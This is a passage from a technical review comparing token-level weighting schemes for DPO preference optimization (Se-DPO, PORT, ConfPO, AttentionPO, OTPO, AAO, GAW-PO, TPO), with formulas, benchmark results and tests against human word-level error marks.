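Se-DPO recomputes its weights at every step after a short warm-up with equal weights. Zhao and colleagues found that the set of tokens with the largest weights changed a great deal during training. In one run, only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth early on were still there at the end, compared with the 20% expected by chance. They compared Se-DPO with a version that computes the weights once, at the end of the warm-up, and freezes them. The reward models PairRM and ArmoRM ranked the training responses.

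| Starting model and ranker | AlpacaEval 2, raw: DPO / fixed / updated | Arena-Hard: DPO / fixed / updated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, PairRM | 41.7 / 42.3 / 47.2 | 30.4 / 31.2 / 42.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 41.2 / 50.6 | 36.2 / 38.3 / 43.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ArmoRM | 29.6 / 30.1 / 34.2 | 23.2 / 23.8 / 28.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 41.2 / 44.4 | 26.4 / 27.3 / 29.6 |

Fixed weights add about half a point to DPO on AlpacaEval 2, while updated weights add 3.6 to 9.8 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that token weights should evolve with the policy. But the fixed weights come from a warm-up that lasts for only about 4% of training, when the policy has barely moved from the reference model and the log-ratios contain little information. The experiment shows that weights taken this early are poor, but not whether good weights have to keep changing. One could test that by taking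 weights from a finished DPO run and holding them fixed during a second run.

With ArmoRM, the 8B model's average answer grew from 1,837 to 2,215 characters, but its length-controlled score still rose from 38.2 to 47.4, so longer answers don't explain most of the improvement. But the gains don't extend to MT-Bench, where the model's score fell from 8.2 with DPO to 6.9. The PairRM version fell from 8.0 to 7.4. It scored above 9 for writing and role play but only 4.5 for reasoning, 4.6 for coding and 3.9 for mathematics. Zhao and colleagues leave this trade-off to future work.

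### PORT compares ranks within a batch

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, address a different problem, preference labels that are simply wrong. If the data mark the worse response as chosen, training pushes every token in the wrong direction. Zhu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the resulting error in the gradient, plus a penalty for moving too far from the original data. The weight that minimises this sum is

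$$w_t\propto\exp\big(-\lambda\,\eta\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\delta_t\rVert\big),\qquad \delta_t=\rho_t^{+}-\rho_t^{-}$$

Here η is the probability that the label is wrong, λ sets how strongly the weights respond, and δ is the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' log-ratios at position *t*. ConfPO uses large gradients to identify useful tokens, but in PORT's theory they are dangerous because a large gradient does more damage when the label is wrong.

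The flip probability is unknown and token gradients are expensive, so PORT uses ranks instead. It pools the probabilities of all chosen and rejected tokens in a batch and gives each token a rank *F*, the fraction of the pool with a lower probability. The weight is

$$w_t=1.5\,\exp\big(-0.3\,(F_t^{-}-F_t^{+})\big)$$

A position gets less weight if the rejected token ranks above the chosen one. (The caption of the paper's overview figure omits the minus sign, which would reverse the rule.) The weights run from 1.11 to 2.02, and Zhu and colleagues don't normalise them, so even the position with the lowest weight gets a slightly larger multiplier than under DPO with the same beta.

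This rule is only loosely linked to the theory. Across 8,752 tokens, the difference in rank had a correlation of 0.45 with the theoretical quantity, which is the gradient size multiplied by a simulated flip probability. A linear fit would explain only about 20% of the variation in that quantity. The derivation also assumes that swapping the two responses leaves the weight unchanged, but swapping them reverses the sign in PORT's exponent, so a discounted position becomes a favoured one.

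Comparing tokens by position also creates a practical problem, because words in the same position may be unrelated. In Zhu and colleagues' example, one response says that Canberra is the capital of Australia and "was purpose-built as a compromise", while the other says that the capital is Sydney, "as it is the largest city". The two line up until the name of the city, but after that PORT compares words from unrelated clauses. If one response is longer, padding fills the remaining positions of the other.

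In the main test, Zhu and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in AlpacaFarm, a dataset of simulated human feedback, and trained LLaMA2-7B on it. A separate reward model scored the answers, with the starting model's average set to 0. PORT scored 3.82 and DPO scored 2.66. The best baseline, SamS, which selects which pairs to train on, scored 3.68. PORT's gain over DPO is large compared with the standard deviations across three runs (0.23 for PORT and 0.12 for DPO), but its 0.14 lead over SamS is well within the variation between runs. On Qwen3-4B, PORT again had the highest reward score, but SamS had a slightly higher GPT-4 win rate (53.8% against 53.6%).

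These results don't show how much the token weights contribute. None of the baselines is a token-level method, although Zhu and colleagues call TIS-DPO the closest related work. They report no run with the rank term switched off, which would be DPO with beta raised by half. Their search over settings suggests such a run is needed. With the rank coefficient at 0.3, raising the constant multiplier from 0.5 to 1.5 increased the margin on held-out pairs from 0.09 to 0.31. With the multiplier at 1.5, the margin stayed between 0.26 and 0.31 as the rank coefficient varied from 0.1 to 0.5.

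In safety training, PORT's advantage over DPO grew as more labels were flipped. With 20% flipped, a classifier judged 56 of 100 PORT responses safe, compared with 45 for DPO. With 40% flipped, the counts were 53 and 38. But a response didn't have to be relevant to count as safe. One PORT response counted as harmless was a rambling account of Mother's Day, given in answer to a question about pushing a sister into a river. The experiments also don't include a run without added label noise, so it is unclear whether the discount hurts performance when the labels are good.

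### One pair under all three rules

Suppose the prompt again asks for the capital of Australia, but this time the model is confidently wrong. The chosen response is "Its capital is Canberra" and the rejected one is "The capital is Sydney". The reference model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.90 and "Canberra" 0.05, and a little training changes these to 0.85 and 0.10. The reference model's entropy is 0.8 at the first word and 0.4 at the city. These numbers are invented.

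Se-DPO's learned network has no fixed formula, so the table uses the plain ratio of reward size to entropy, rescaled to an average of 1. ConfPO's weights are relative to SimPO's. The table calculates PORT's weights as if the eight tokens were the whole batch.

| Token | Policy probability | Log-ratio | ConfPO | Se-DPO ratio | PORT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its (chosen) | 0.06 | +0.18 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.39 |
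| capital (chosen) | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| is (chosen) | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Canberra (chosen) | 0.10 | +0.69 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.39 |
| The (rejected) | 0.57 | −0.05 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.39 |
| capital (rejected) | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| is (rejected) | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Sydney (rejected) | 0.85 | −0.06 | 0 | 2.8 | 1.39 |

ConfPO puts the entire penalty for the rejected answer on "The", because the answer's average token probability is 0.82 and the probability of "Sydney" is just above that. The Se-DPO ratio gives the largest weights to the two cities, but only if training has already moved their probabilities in the right direction. At the start, every log-ratio is 0, so the ratio can't distinguish between tokens. PORT gives the cities less weight than "capital" and "is", because "Sydney" outranks "Canberra".

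If someone had flipped the label, PORT would raise the weight on the cities to 1.62, reinforcing the wrong answer. It would do the opposite for a model that already favoured "Canberra". In general, PORT gives more weight to labels that agree with the model's current probabilities. This helps where the model is right more often than the annotators, and hurts on the misconceptions that human feedback is supposed to correct.

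PORT is also sensitive to small changes in wording. If the chosen response were "Its capital city is Canberra", the rule would compare "Sydney" with "is" and "Canberra" with padding.

### Surprise is not fault

The example shows two ways probabilities can mislead. "Its" is an unusual opening but not a better one, and the model gives a high probability to "Sydney", the only error. A token may have a low probability because it is rare, stylistic or one of many good options. Factual errors that a model makes consistently are likely to have high probabilities, as "Sydney" does.

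Yoon and colleagues answer mainly with their training results. They also illustrate the rule with a prompt to put five numbers in descending order and give the first number in the new list. In the rejected response, ConfPO selects the wrong final answer but skips the second digit of "22", which is easy to predict after the first. This example shows that the rule can find an error, but not how often it does. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the method lacks a full theoretical explanation.

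The case for ConfPO doesn't depend on surprising tokens being faulty. The preference label still decides whether a token's probability goes up or down, and the updates to an irrelevant word such as "Its" tend to cancel across the dataset, as they do under plain DPO. But this doesn't help with "Sydney", because a token above the threshold gets no direct penalty however often it appears in rejected answers. ConfPO starts to penalise it only if other training lowers its probability below its response's average.

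Zhao and colleagues discuss a related complaint that the implicit reward gives too much importance to punctuation and line breaks. They attribute this to early training, before the rewards settle. In their examples from the trained model, variable names get more weight than comment markers in code, and line breaks get high weights in poetry, where they are part of the structure. The examples are plausible, but without human labels for the same tokens, we can't tell from them how often the weights are right.

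Se-DPO handles a confident falsehood better in principle, because low entropy increases a token's weight. However, the token's log-ratio is hard to move. In the toy model with one alternative, a training step changes the log-probability of a token at 0.95 by only a hundredth as much as that of a token at 0.5. A confident error therefore has a small implicit reward at first, and so a small weight under the proposition's formula, when it most needs correcting.

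Zhu and colleagues treat a rejected token's unexpectedly high rank as a sign that the label is wrong. They have some evidence that a model's probabilities indicate which labels to trust. On 128 pairs, they measured how far the untrained policy ranked the chosen response above the rejected one. A separate reward model matched the true label on 82.8% of the widely separated pairs and 59.4% of the others. But the reported separations are never negative, so the test contains no pair in which the policy clearly ranked the rejected response higher. Such pairs are needed to tell whether a high rank more often means a wrong label or a confident mistake by the policy.

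### Protecting unlikely tokens in the chosen response

TAB-PO uses low probability for a narrower purpose. It keeps the ordinary DPO loss and adds a term that raises the probability of chosen tokens about which the policy is unsure:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{t\in G}-\log\pi_\theta(y_t^{+}\mid h_t^{+}),\qquad G=\{t:\pi_\theta(y_t^{+}\mid h_t^{+})<0.87\}$$

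The term is 0 if *G* is empty, and λ is 0.5 in the reference setting. The term is meant to stop DPO from lowering the probability of rare but correct tokens when the two responses are nearly identical. The method was built for extracting structured records from text, where the chosen response is the correct record. The model should therefore learn any surprising token in it, so the objection about style is weak here. The method adds nothing to DPO's usual penalty for confident errors in the rejected record.

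*TAB-PO* reports clear gains on this kind of task. With Llama-3.2-3B, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for finding relations between scientific terms was 46.7, against 39.6 for DPO, averaged over three runs. The threshold mattered a great deal on a second task, assigning detailed codes to messages between patients and clinicians. F1 was 78.1 at the usual threshold of 0.87 but only 48.6 at 0.25, far below DPO's 70.7, so restricting the extra term to the most surprising tokens was worse than leaving it out. A threshold of 0.95, which also covers tokens to which the model already gives a fairly high probability, gave 77.9. The ablation has no run that applies the term to every token in the chosen response, so it isn't clear that selecting tokens by probability was necessary.

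## Can attention, text matching or gradients find the tokens that matter?

If a model gives "Sydney" a high probability as the capital of Australia, its output probabilities won't reveal the error, but other quantities inside the model might. Huang and colleagues have the model judge the two answers and use its attention to estimate which tokens the verdict drew on. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Li, Huzhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2025) match tokens across the two answers to estimate what they share and where they differ. Dutulescu and colleagues compare gradients to estimate how much penalising a rejected token would damage chosen responses. None of these methods directly estimates which words made an answer worse, though the tokens they identify may overlap with those words.

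### Attention from a verdict

AttentionPO, a method by Huang and colleagues, shows the starting model both responses without the preference label and has it reply "A" or "B". It records the last layer's attention from that reply token to every token in the two responses, averaged over the heads. It then repeats the process with the responses in the opposite order and averages the two results.

Models tend to put a lot of attention on the first token of a text whatever it says, an effect called an attention sink. Here the first token of a response took 8% to 13% of the response's attention. AttentionPO therefore fixes its weight at 1 and divides the rest by attention:

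$$w_1=1,\qquad w_t=(|y|-1)\,\frac{A_t}{\sum_{q\ge 2}A_q}\quad\text{for }t\ge 2$$

*A*ₜ is the averaged attention to token *t* and |*y*| is the number of tokens in the response. If the tokens in a five-token response have averaged attention of 0.10, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, their weights are 1, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2, which average 1.

In practice the weights can be extreme. In one dataset, where the average response had 269 tokens, the heaviest token in a chosen response took 12% of the total on average, which is a weight of about 33. Huang and colleagues' error bound is useful only for mild weights, so it is of little help here.

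They trained two versions of Llama-3-8B, one with basic supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and one with Meta's fuller instruction tuning. The table gives averages over three evaluation runs judged by GPT-4o-mini.

| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | DPO | 21.9 | 17.0 | 6.58 | 38.3 |
| SFT | OTPO | 22.4 | 13.6 | 6.22 | 45.6 |
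| SFT | SimPO | 29.8 | 27.2 | 6.10 | 46.0 |
| SFT | AttentionPO | 21.7 | 20.5 | 6.54 | 50.8 |
| Instruct | DPO | 49.0 | 45.0 | 6.72 | 55.3 |
| Instruct | OTPO | 52.3 | 45.0 | 6.89 | 52.5 |
| Instruct | SimPO | 57.0 | 48.2 | 6.52 | 55.9 |
| Instruct | AttentionPO | 60.2 | 57.7 | 7.14 | 52.3 |

AttentionPO has the best average rank for both models, but its gains vary by benchmark. With the Instruct model, it leads by a wide margin on AlpacaEval but falls below DPO on Arena-Hard. With the SFT model, it gains 12 points on Arena-Hard and nothing on length-controlled AlpacaEval. Huang and colleagues took their DPO models from earlier work instead of training new ones with their own settings and every weight at 1, so part of the difference between AttentionPO and DPO may come from the settings.

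Their ablations on the Instruct model are more informative about the weights. The ablation numbers come from single evaluation runs, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Version | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.0 | 44.7 | 6.73 | 54.0 |
| AttentionPO | 60.8 | 58.3 | 7.19 | 52.1 |
| Attention sink left in | 61.1 | 57.3 | 6.93 | 51.6 |
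| Weighted average instead of weighted sum | 62.0 | 55.7 | 6.79 | 44.6 |
| Attention combined across layers | 54.8 | 54.9 | 6.71 | 48.2 |
| Attention taken from the SFT model | 48.5 | 44.7 | 6.99 | 45.7 |
| Importance scores written by the model | 58.0 | 57.8 | 6.89 | 61.4 |

Training the Instruct model with the weaker SFT model's attention eliminated its gain over DPO on AlpacaEval. In the other direction, training the SFT model with the Instruct model's attention raised its Arena-Hard score from 49.7 to 58.2 and its length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 21.6 to 27.0. These swaps leave the loss and the average weight unchanged, so they are good evidence that it matters which tokens get the weight.

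They don't show that attention is the best way to choose those tokens. For the last row, the model divided each response into short parts and wrote an importance score from 1 to 5 for each. It often failed to reproduce the response accurately, so only about 10,000 of 60,000 pairs were usable. Huang and colleagues therefore trained on them for five passes instead of one. Even so, this version had the highest Arena-Hard score.

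### Whether attention explains the verdict

Researchers have long disagreed about whether attention explains a model's output. According to Huang and colleagues, early studies found attention heads that track linguistic relations, such as which noun a pronoun refers to. Jain and Wallace (2019) and Serrano and Smith (2019) then showed that one can change a model's attention without changing its prediction. Others replied that attention is still a useful, if incomplete, signal when read in context. Huang and colleagues take no side and say their method doesn't assume attention is interpretable.

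The objection matters for reading attention weights as credit, because if several attention patterns can produce the same verdict, the one a model happens to have is only one possible explanation of it. The last layer adds another difficulty, because the numbers stored at each position there already combine information from earlier text, so attention to a full stop may reflect the sentence before it.

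Attention rollout is meant to correct for this by tracing attention back through all the layers. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that it matches known token importance better than raw attention does. But in this experiment, weighting tokens by rollout during training (the "combined across layers" row in the table) gave worse results on every benchmark than weighting them by the last layer's attention alone.

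Attention weights also don't distinguish between tokens the judge model draws on as strengths and those it draws on as faults. If a rejected answer names the right capital but gives the wrong date, and most of the attention goes to the capital, AttentionPO penalises the correct word most. The method also keeps pairs on which the judge's verdict disagrees with the preference label, where the attention may reflect reasons for the wrong choice.

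Huang and colleagues list the tokens with the highest average share of a response's weight, and many are words such as "True", "No" and "Negative". These could be the decisive words in classification answers. But even with equal weights, each token in an eight-token answer has a 12.5% share, so the list partly picks out words that occur in short answers. A more direct test would be to replace a heavily weighted word and check whether the verdict changes.

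### Two opposite uses of shared content

Li, Huzhang and colleagues' method, OTPO, gives more weight to tokens that have a counterpart in the other response. It finds counterparts with optimal transport, a way of computing the cheapest plan for moving one set of quantities onto another. Each token starts with a quantity of about 1, and moving some of it from a chosen token to a rejected one costs more if their hidden embeddings, which depend on the context, are further apart. The plan Γ solves

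$$\min_{\Gamma\ge 0}\;\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}\lVert u_i^{+}-u_j^{-}\rVert+\epsilon_1\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}\log\Gamma_{ij}+\epsilon_2\big(D_{\text{KL}}(\Gamma\mathbf{1},\mathbf{1})+D_{\text{KL}}(\Gamma^{\top}\mathbf{1},\mathbf{1})\big)$$

where *u* is a token's last-layer hidden embedding. The second term spreads the plan over several pairs, and the third keeps each token's total near 1. A token's weight is its total in the plan, rescaled so that the weights of each response add up to the length of the shorter one.

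Suppose each response has one token that answers the question and one that elaborates. If the two answer tokens are 1 apart and every other pair is 3 apart, the settings for the 8B model on UltraFeedback (ε₁ = 1 and ε₂ = 0.2) give the answer tokens a weight of 1.5 and the others 0.5. In the paper's example, the words of "The capital of France is Paris" get weights above 1.5, while "known for its art" gets less than 0.7.

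The rationale is that there are many ways to embellish an answer, so the text two responses share is more likely to address the question. This is a reasonable way to find relevant tokens, but a relevant token doesn't necessarily deserve credit for the preference. If both answers correctly name Paris, "Paris" can't be why one of them was preferred.

OTPO makes more sense when the two answers differ at corresponding tokens. If one has "Canberra" where the other has "Sydney", after nearly the same text, the hidden embeddings of the two words may be close, and both would then get a large weight. The method is weakest when the rejected answer loses because it added an invented detail, since a detail with no counterpart in the chosen answer gets a small weight.

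On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, OTPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from DPO's 48.1 to 53.4. But equal weights with the same total reached 52.6, so most of the gain came from giving the two responses equal total weight. When Li, Huzhang and colleagues kept the transport weights but rescaled them to average 1 in each response, the score was only 48.5. In a human evaluation on 50 questions, two experts preferred OTPO's answers to the starting model's 62% and 64% of the time, compared with 46% and 50% for DPO's answers. However, the experts' judgements correlated at only 0.37.

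They also compared the weights with a reward model, ArmoRM, which had ranked the training responses. They replaced one token at a time with padding and measured how far the score fell. The drops in score had a correlation of 0.76 with the transport weights, and they use the Paris answer as an illustration. Unlike attention, this test measures the effect of changing the text. But it only shows what made one answer score well, not why that answer scored better than the other.

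Li, Yin and colleagues' method, AAO, does the opposite and suppresses shared content. They argue that DPO sends the model conflicting signals about words that occur in both responses. But these signals cancel completely where the contexts are identical, so the conflict is a problem only where they cancel partially. They acknowledge that the effect needs a more rigorous analysis.

AAO compares input embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each vocabulary token before it takes the context into account. *S*ₜ is a token's highest cosine similarity to any token in the other response, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. (The printed formula rescales each token's similarities separately, which would give every token a score of 1. The text describes rescaling over all pairs of tokens.) The weight is

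$$w_t=\begin{cases}(1-S_t)^2&\text{if }S_t>a\\1&\text{if }b\le S_t\le a\\1+S_t&\text{if }S_t<b\end{cases}$$

A small network learns the thresholds *a* and *b* during training. A word in both responses has a similarity of 1 and so a weight of 0. Oddly, the weight of distinctive tokens rises with similarity, so a token with a similarity of 0.2 gets a weight of 1.2, while one with a similarity of 0 gets a weight of 1.

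AAO can miss an error because it ignores context when it matches tokens. If the chosen answer is "Canberra, not Sydney" and the rejected one is "Sydney, not Canberra", every word in one answer also occurs in the other, so every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing from the pair. Dutulescu and colleagues give a less extreme example from arithmetic. The rejected answer uses the wrong number, 2, in a calculation, but the chosen answer contains a 2 elsewhere, so AAO treats the incorrect 2 as shared.

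AAO nevertheless did well in Li, Yin and colleagues' tests. On the Llama-3.1-8B base model, it scored 41.0 on Arena-Hard, compared with 26.0 for DPO and 25.4 for random weights. The weights may not explain all of the gain, because the network that sets the thresholds adds another loss. One part of this loss favours a higher log-probability for the chosen response, and Li, Yin and colleagues describe it as encouraging the model itself to raise that probability. If this part does train the policy, it resembles the fine-tuning term that helps keep the probability of chosen responses from falling under DPO. It is unclear whether the random-weight run included it. In Dutulescu and colleagues' comparison, a version of AAO with fixed thresholds scored slightly below DPO.

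OTPO and AAO treat shared words in opposite ways, and both papers report gains over DPO. Benchmark gains alone therefore can't show whether shared content deserves more credit or less.

### What a penalty would damage

GAW-PO, Dutulescu and colleagues' method, estimates a side effect of training. Let *g*⁻ₜ be the gradient of a rejected token's log-probability and *g*⁺ the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability. A small step of size η that makes the rejected token less likely changes the chosen response's log-probability by about

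$$-\eta\,\langle g_t^{-},g^{+}\rangle$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, penalising the token also makes the chosen response less likely, so GAW-PO reduces the penalty.

It compares each rejected token with two directions. The pair direction comes from the chosen response to the same prompt, and the dataset direction is the average over all chosen responses. The token's score is the larger of the two inner products:

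$$g_{\text{pair}}^{+}=\sum_i\frac{\nabla\log\pi(y_i^{+}\mid h_i^{+})}{2(1-p_i)},\qquad s_t=\max\big(\langle g_t^{-},g_{\text{pair}}^{+}\rangle,\langle g_t^{-},g_{\text{data}}^{+}\rangle\big),\qquad w_t=\sigma\Big(\frac{-s_t}{\max_{q}|s_q|}\Big)$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of chosen token *i*. Dividing by 2(1 − *p*ᵢ) stops a few surprising tokens from dominating the pair direction. The ratio in the last formula lies between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The weights therefore always reduce DPO's penalty, by more than a quarter even for the most harmful token.

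For example, the confidently wrong model from the previous section gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.85 and "Canberra" 0.10. The table uses a toy version in which only the output layer has gradients, words in the same position have identical hidden embeddings, words in different positions don't interact, and the dataset direction plays no part.

| Rejected word | Chosen word in the same position | Score | Weight |
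|---|---|---|---|
| The | Its | −0.09 | 0.68 |
| capital | capital | +0.10 | 0.30 |
| is | is | +0.05 | 0.40 |
| Sydney | Canberra | −0.12 | 0.73 |

"Sydney" gets the largest weight because raising its probability lowers that of "Canberra". ConfPO ignored "Sydney" because the model gave it a high probability. But "The" gets nearly as much weight, because raising its probability lowers that of "Its". The dataset direction can help because many chosen responses open with "The". The gradient for "The" may therefore align with the average, and taking the larger of the two scores would then lower its penalty. In the real data, the pair direction determined the score for 79% of rejected tokens and the dataset direction for the rest.

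Comparing gradients over all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model for every token would take too much computation, so Dutulescu and colleagues use a low-rank probe. They split each weight matrix into a frozen remainder and its 64 strongest components, stored as two smaller matrices, and compute gradients only for the smaller matrices. This leaves the model's output unchanged and reduces the comparison to about 160 million parameters. A single pass through the model can give the inner product of every rejected token's gradient with one direction, without storing each gradient. The probe is never trained. Once the token weights are fixed, DPO trains the full model. Dutulescu and colleagues have not measured how closely alignment in the probe follows alignment over all parameters.

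Because gradients depend on context, GAW-PO can give two uses of the same word different weights. In one rejected answer that classifies oxides, "acid" gets a low weight where it is correct and a high weight where it is wrong, whereas AAO would weight both the same. TI-DPO, another gradient method, measures only how strongly the model's output depends on each token and combines this with a preference for certain positions. This can identify an influential token, but it doesn't show whether penalising that token would help or harm the chosen response.

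The case for GAW-PO is that it estimates a signed effect of the training step itself. It beat DPO on average, and in a control run it beat equal weights with the same mean. However, protecting chosen responses only helps where they are good. If both answers misread a clock in the same way, the wrong time in the rejected answer will probably align with the chosen response and get a reduced penalty. The same error in the chosen answer keeps its full upward push, so training makes the error more likely, whereas under DPO the two pushes would largely cancel.

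The formula also scales each score relative to the largest one in the same response. Even if all the inner products are tiny, at least one token still reaches an end of the range. Small differences that mean little can therefore produce the same spread of weights as strong conflicts.

### When the fault is an extra sentence

When an annotator deletes a hallucinated sentence from the end of an answer, the rejected response is the chosen one plus that sentence. The shared text cancels under plain DPO, so the penalty falls almost entirely on the hallucinated sentence.

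AttentionPO would increase this penalty if the verdict depended heavily on the false sentence. OTPO would probably reduce it, because the sentence has no counterpart in the chosen answer. AAO would remove the penalty from any word in the sentence that also occurs earlier, such as the name of the person it is about. GAW-PO would keep about half the penalty on words whose gradients are unrelated to those of chosen responses, and its net effect on the shared text would be to raise its probability. On such a pair, OTPO, AAO and GAW-PO could therefore weaken a penalty that DPO already puts in the right place.

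## Do automatic signals match or replace human corrections?

Token weights can improve training even if they fall on words that nobody would mark as wrong. There are therefore two separate questions: whether automatic scores agree with human marks, and whether a model trained without human corrections does as well as one trained with them. Research on translation and mathematics gives some evidence about agreement, and research on image description gives the most direct comparison of training results.

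### Ten tokens, two of them marked

Suppose a model describes a photograph as "Three dogs sleep on the red sofa near a window", with each word counting as one token. An annotator marks "Three" and "red" as wrong. An automatic method scores every word for how likely it is to be wrong, and "Three", "sofa", "window" and "red" score highest, in that order.

Precision is the share of the selected words that the annotator marked. Recall is the share of the marked words that the method selected. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). All three depend on how many words the method selects.

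| Words selected | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| Top 3 | 33% | 50% | 0.40 |
| Top 4 | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |
| All 10 | 20% | 100% | 0.33 |

Simply selecting everything gives an F1 of 0.33, so an F1 score means little unless we know how common errors are.

Ranking accuracy needs no cut-off. It is the share of all pairs of one marked and one unmarked word in which the marked word scores higher. Here the method gets 14 of the 16 pairs right, or 87.5%, while random scores would get about half. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at the ranks of the marked words, here (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. In a large dataset, random scores have an average precision close to the share of tokens that people marked. That share is often below 20%. In *Learning from others' mistakes* (2024), it averages 11.0% for English–German translations and 13.6% for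 Chinese–English ones.

### Uncertainty and translators' edits

Translation is a good test of agreement because people routinely correct machine output word by word. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether translation models are less certain about the words that people change. The first dataset, DivEMT, has one set of human edits for translations of Wikipedia text. WMT24 has error spans marked by annotators, and QE4PE has six sets of edits by professional translators.

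The table gives average precision on each dataset and the best F1 on QE4PE. Besides surprisal and entropy, the table includes surprisal variance, which measures how much a word's surprisal varies across ten runs with random parts of the network switched off. XCOMET is a separate model trained on errors that people marked, and the version here uses its confidence in each error.

| Score | DivEMT | WMT24 | QE4PE | QE4PE, best F1 |
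|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Surprisal | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Entropy | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Surprisal variance | 0.47 | – | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Attention entropy, average | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| XCOMET-XXL with confidence | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Another human editor, average | – | – | 0.28 | 0.41 |

Uncertainty is only weakly related to errors. On QE4PE, surprisal closes a little over a third of the F1 gap between random scores and another human editor, and surprisal variance closes half. These figures overstate how well the automatic scores do, because their F1 is calculated at the cut-off that works best on the test labels, whereas an editor's decision to change a word or leave it alone has no cut-off to tune.

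The editors also disagree a lot with each other, with an average F1 of 0.41. The automatic scores tracked the edits more closely when Sarti and colleagues counted how many editors had changed each word instead of relying on one editor. Some of the automatic scores' apparent failure is therefore due to noise in the human marks.

The surprisal result modestly supports ConfPO's rule of training on low-probability tokens, because improbable words in translations are wrong somewhat more often than others. The entropy result counts against Se-DPO's theoretical formula, which gives high-entropy positions less weight. In these translations, that would shift weight away from errors, although Se-DPO's learned network need not follow the formula. The attention measure, which describes how widely attention spreads over the preceding text, barely beats chance. AttentionPO instead uses a model's attention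 as it compares two answers, which this experiment didn't test.

### Finding the first wrong step

In mathematics, people have marked whole steps instead of tokens. ProcessBench contains 3,400 test cases in which human experts identified the first wrong step of a solution or confirmed that every step was correct, according to *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025). *ProcessBench* (2024) scores a method by F1, the harmonic mean of how often it finds the exact first error in faulty solutions and how often it accepts correct ones. A method that accepts 80% of correct solutions but finds the first error in only 30% of faulty ones would score about 44%.

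Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested DPO's implicit reward using an 8-billion-parameter model trained with a DPO-style loss on labels for final answers only. Its F1 averaged 43.2%, with 72.1% on school arithmetic but only 28.0% and 26.7% on the two sets of olympiad-level problems. A model trained on step labels averaged 78.3% and stayed above 70% on every set, but it has 72 billion parameters, so the gap reflects size as well as supervision.

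*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) gives some evidence that size is only part of the explanation. In that paper, a model trained on automatically estimated step labels had a very low F1, and the paper concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for locating errors. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result: a step scorer trained without supervision captures much of the judging ability of its underlying language model. The information about errors then comes from the mathematical knowledge already in that model.

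Nikulkov also ran a weaker test on general preference data, using only the first half of each response to predict which one people or a judge model preferred. With Qwen3 8B, the DPO-style reward was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 52.0% for an ordinary reward model, which is trained to score only finished responses. DPO's token rewards therefore carry information about preference before the end of an answer. But the test adds up the rewards of hundreds of tokens, so it can't show whether the faulty ones were penalised. The reward may also be detecting a general difference in style between the two responses.

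### Pictures instead of tests

None of the work on token weights discussed so far tests its weights against words that people marked, and a search found no such test of DPO's implicit rewards. These papers mostly give highlighted examples, which can't show how often a method succeeds. The examples include the figure in TIS-DPO and the response pair in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) on which DPO's rewards are nearly uniform across tokens.

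Checking that token credit is stable over training doesn't substitute for comparing it with human corrections. In their Se-DPO work, Zhao and colleagues compare each token's credit during training with its credit at the end of the same run, and find that the correlation rises from 0.49 to 1. The final value has to be 1 because the credit is then compared with itself. A method that consistently favoured punctuation would also pass this test.

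A proper test would be easy to run. The RLHF-V dataset already shows which words the annotators replaced, so one could score the words in its answers with any automatic method and compute the average precision against the replaced words. Several groups have trained on this dataset without using the word-level marks, but they report only how well the trained model did.

### Comparing a clear image with a noisy one

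Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation*, did exactly that. Their method, TPO, looks for words that depend on the image. The model reads the same answer twice, once with the original image *v* and once with a version *v*′ corrupted by random noise. The score for each token is

$$s_t=\ell(y_t\mid v,h_t)-\ell(y_t\mid v',h_t)$$

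where ℓ is the logit, the number a model gives each word before converting these numbers into probabilities. If the logit of "dogs" is 6 with the clear image and 4 with the noisy one, *s* is 2. A word such as "the" should have a score closer to 0, because grammar predicts it without the picture. TPO turns the score into a factor

$$c_t=\begin{cases}0.5+\sigma(s_t)&\text{in the chosen response}\\1.5-\sigma(s_t)&\text{in the rejected response}\end{cases}$$

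which is 1 when the noise makes no difference. With *s* at 2, it is 1.38 in a chosen response and 0.62 in a rejected one.

TPO multiplies each token's probability by this factor. Inside a logarithm, multiplication becomes addition, so the margin is

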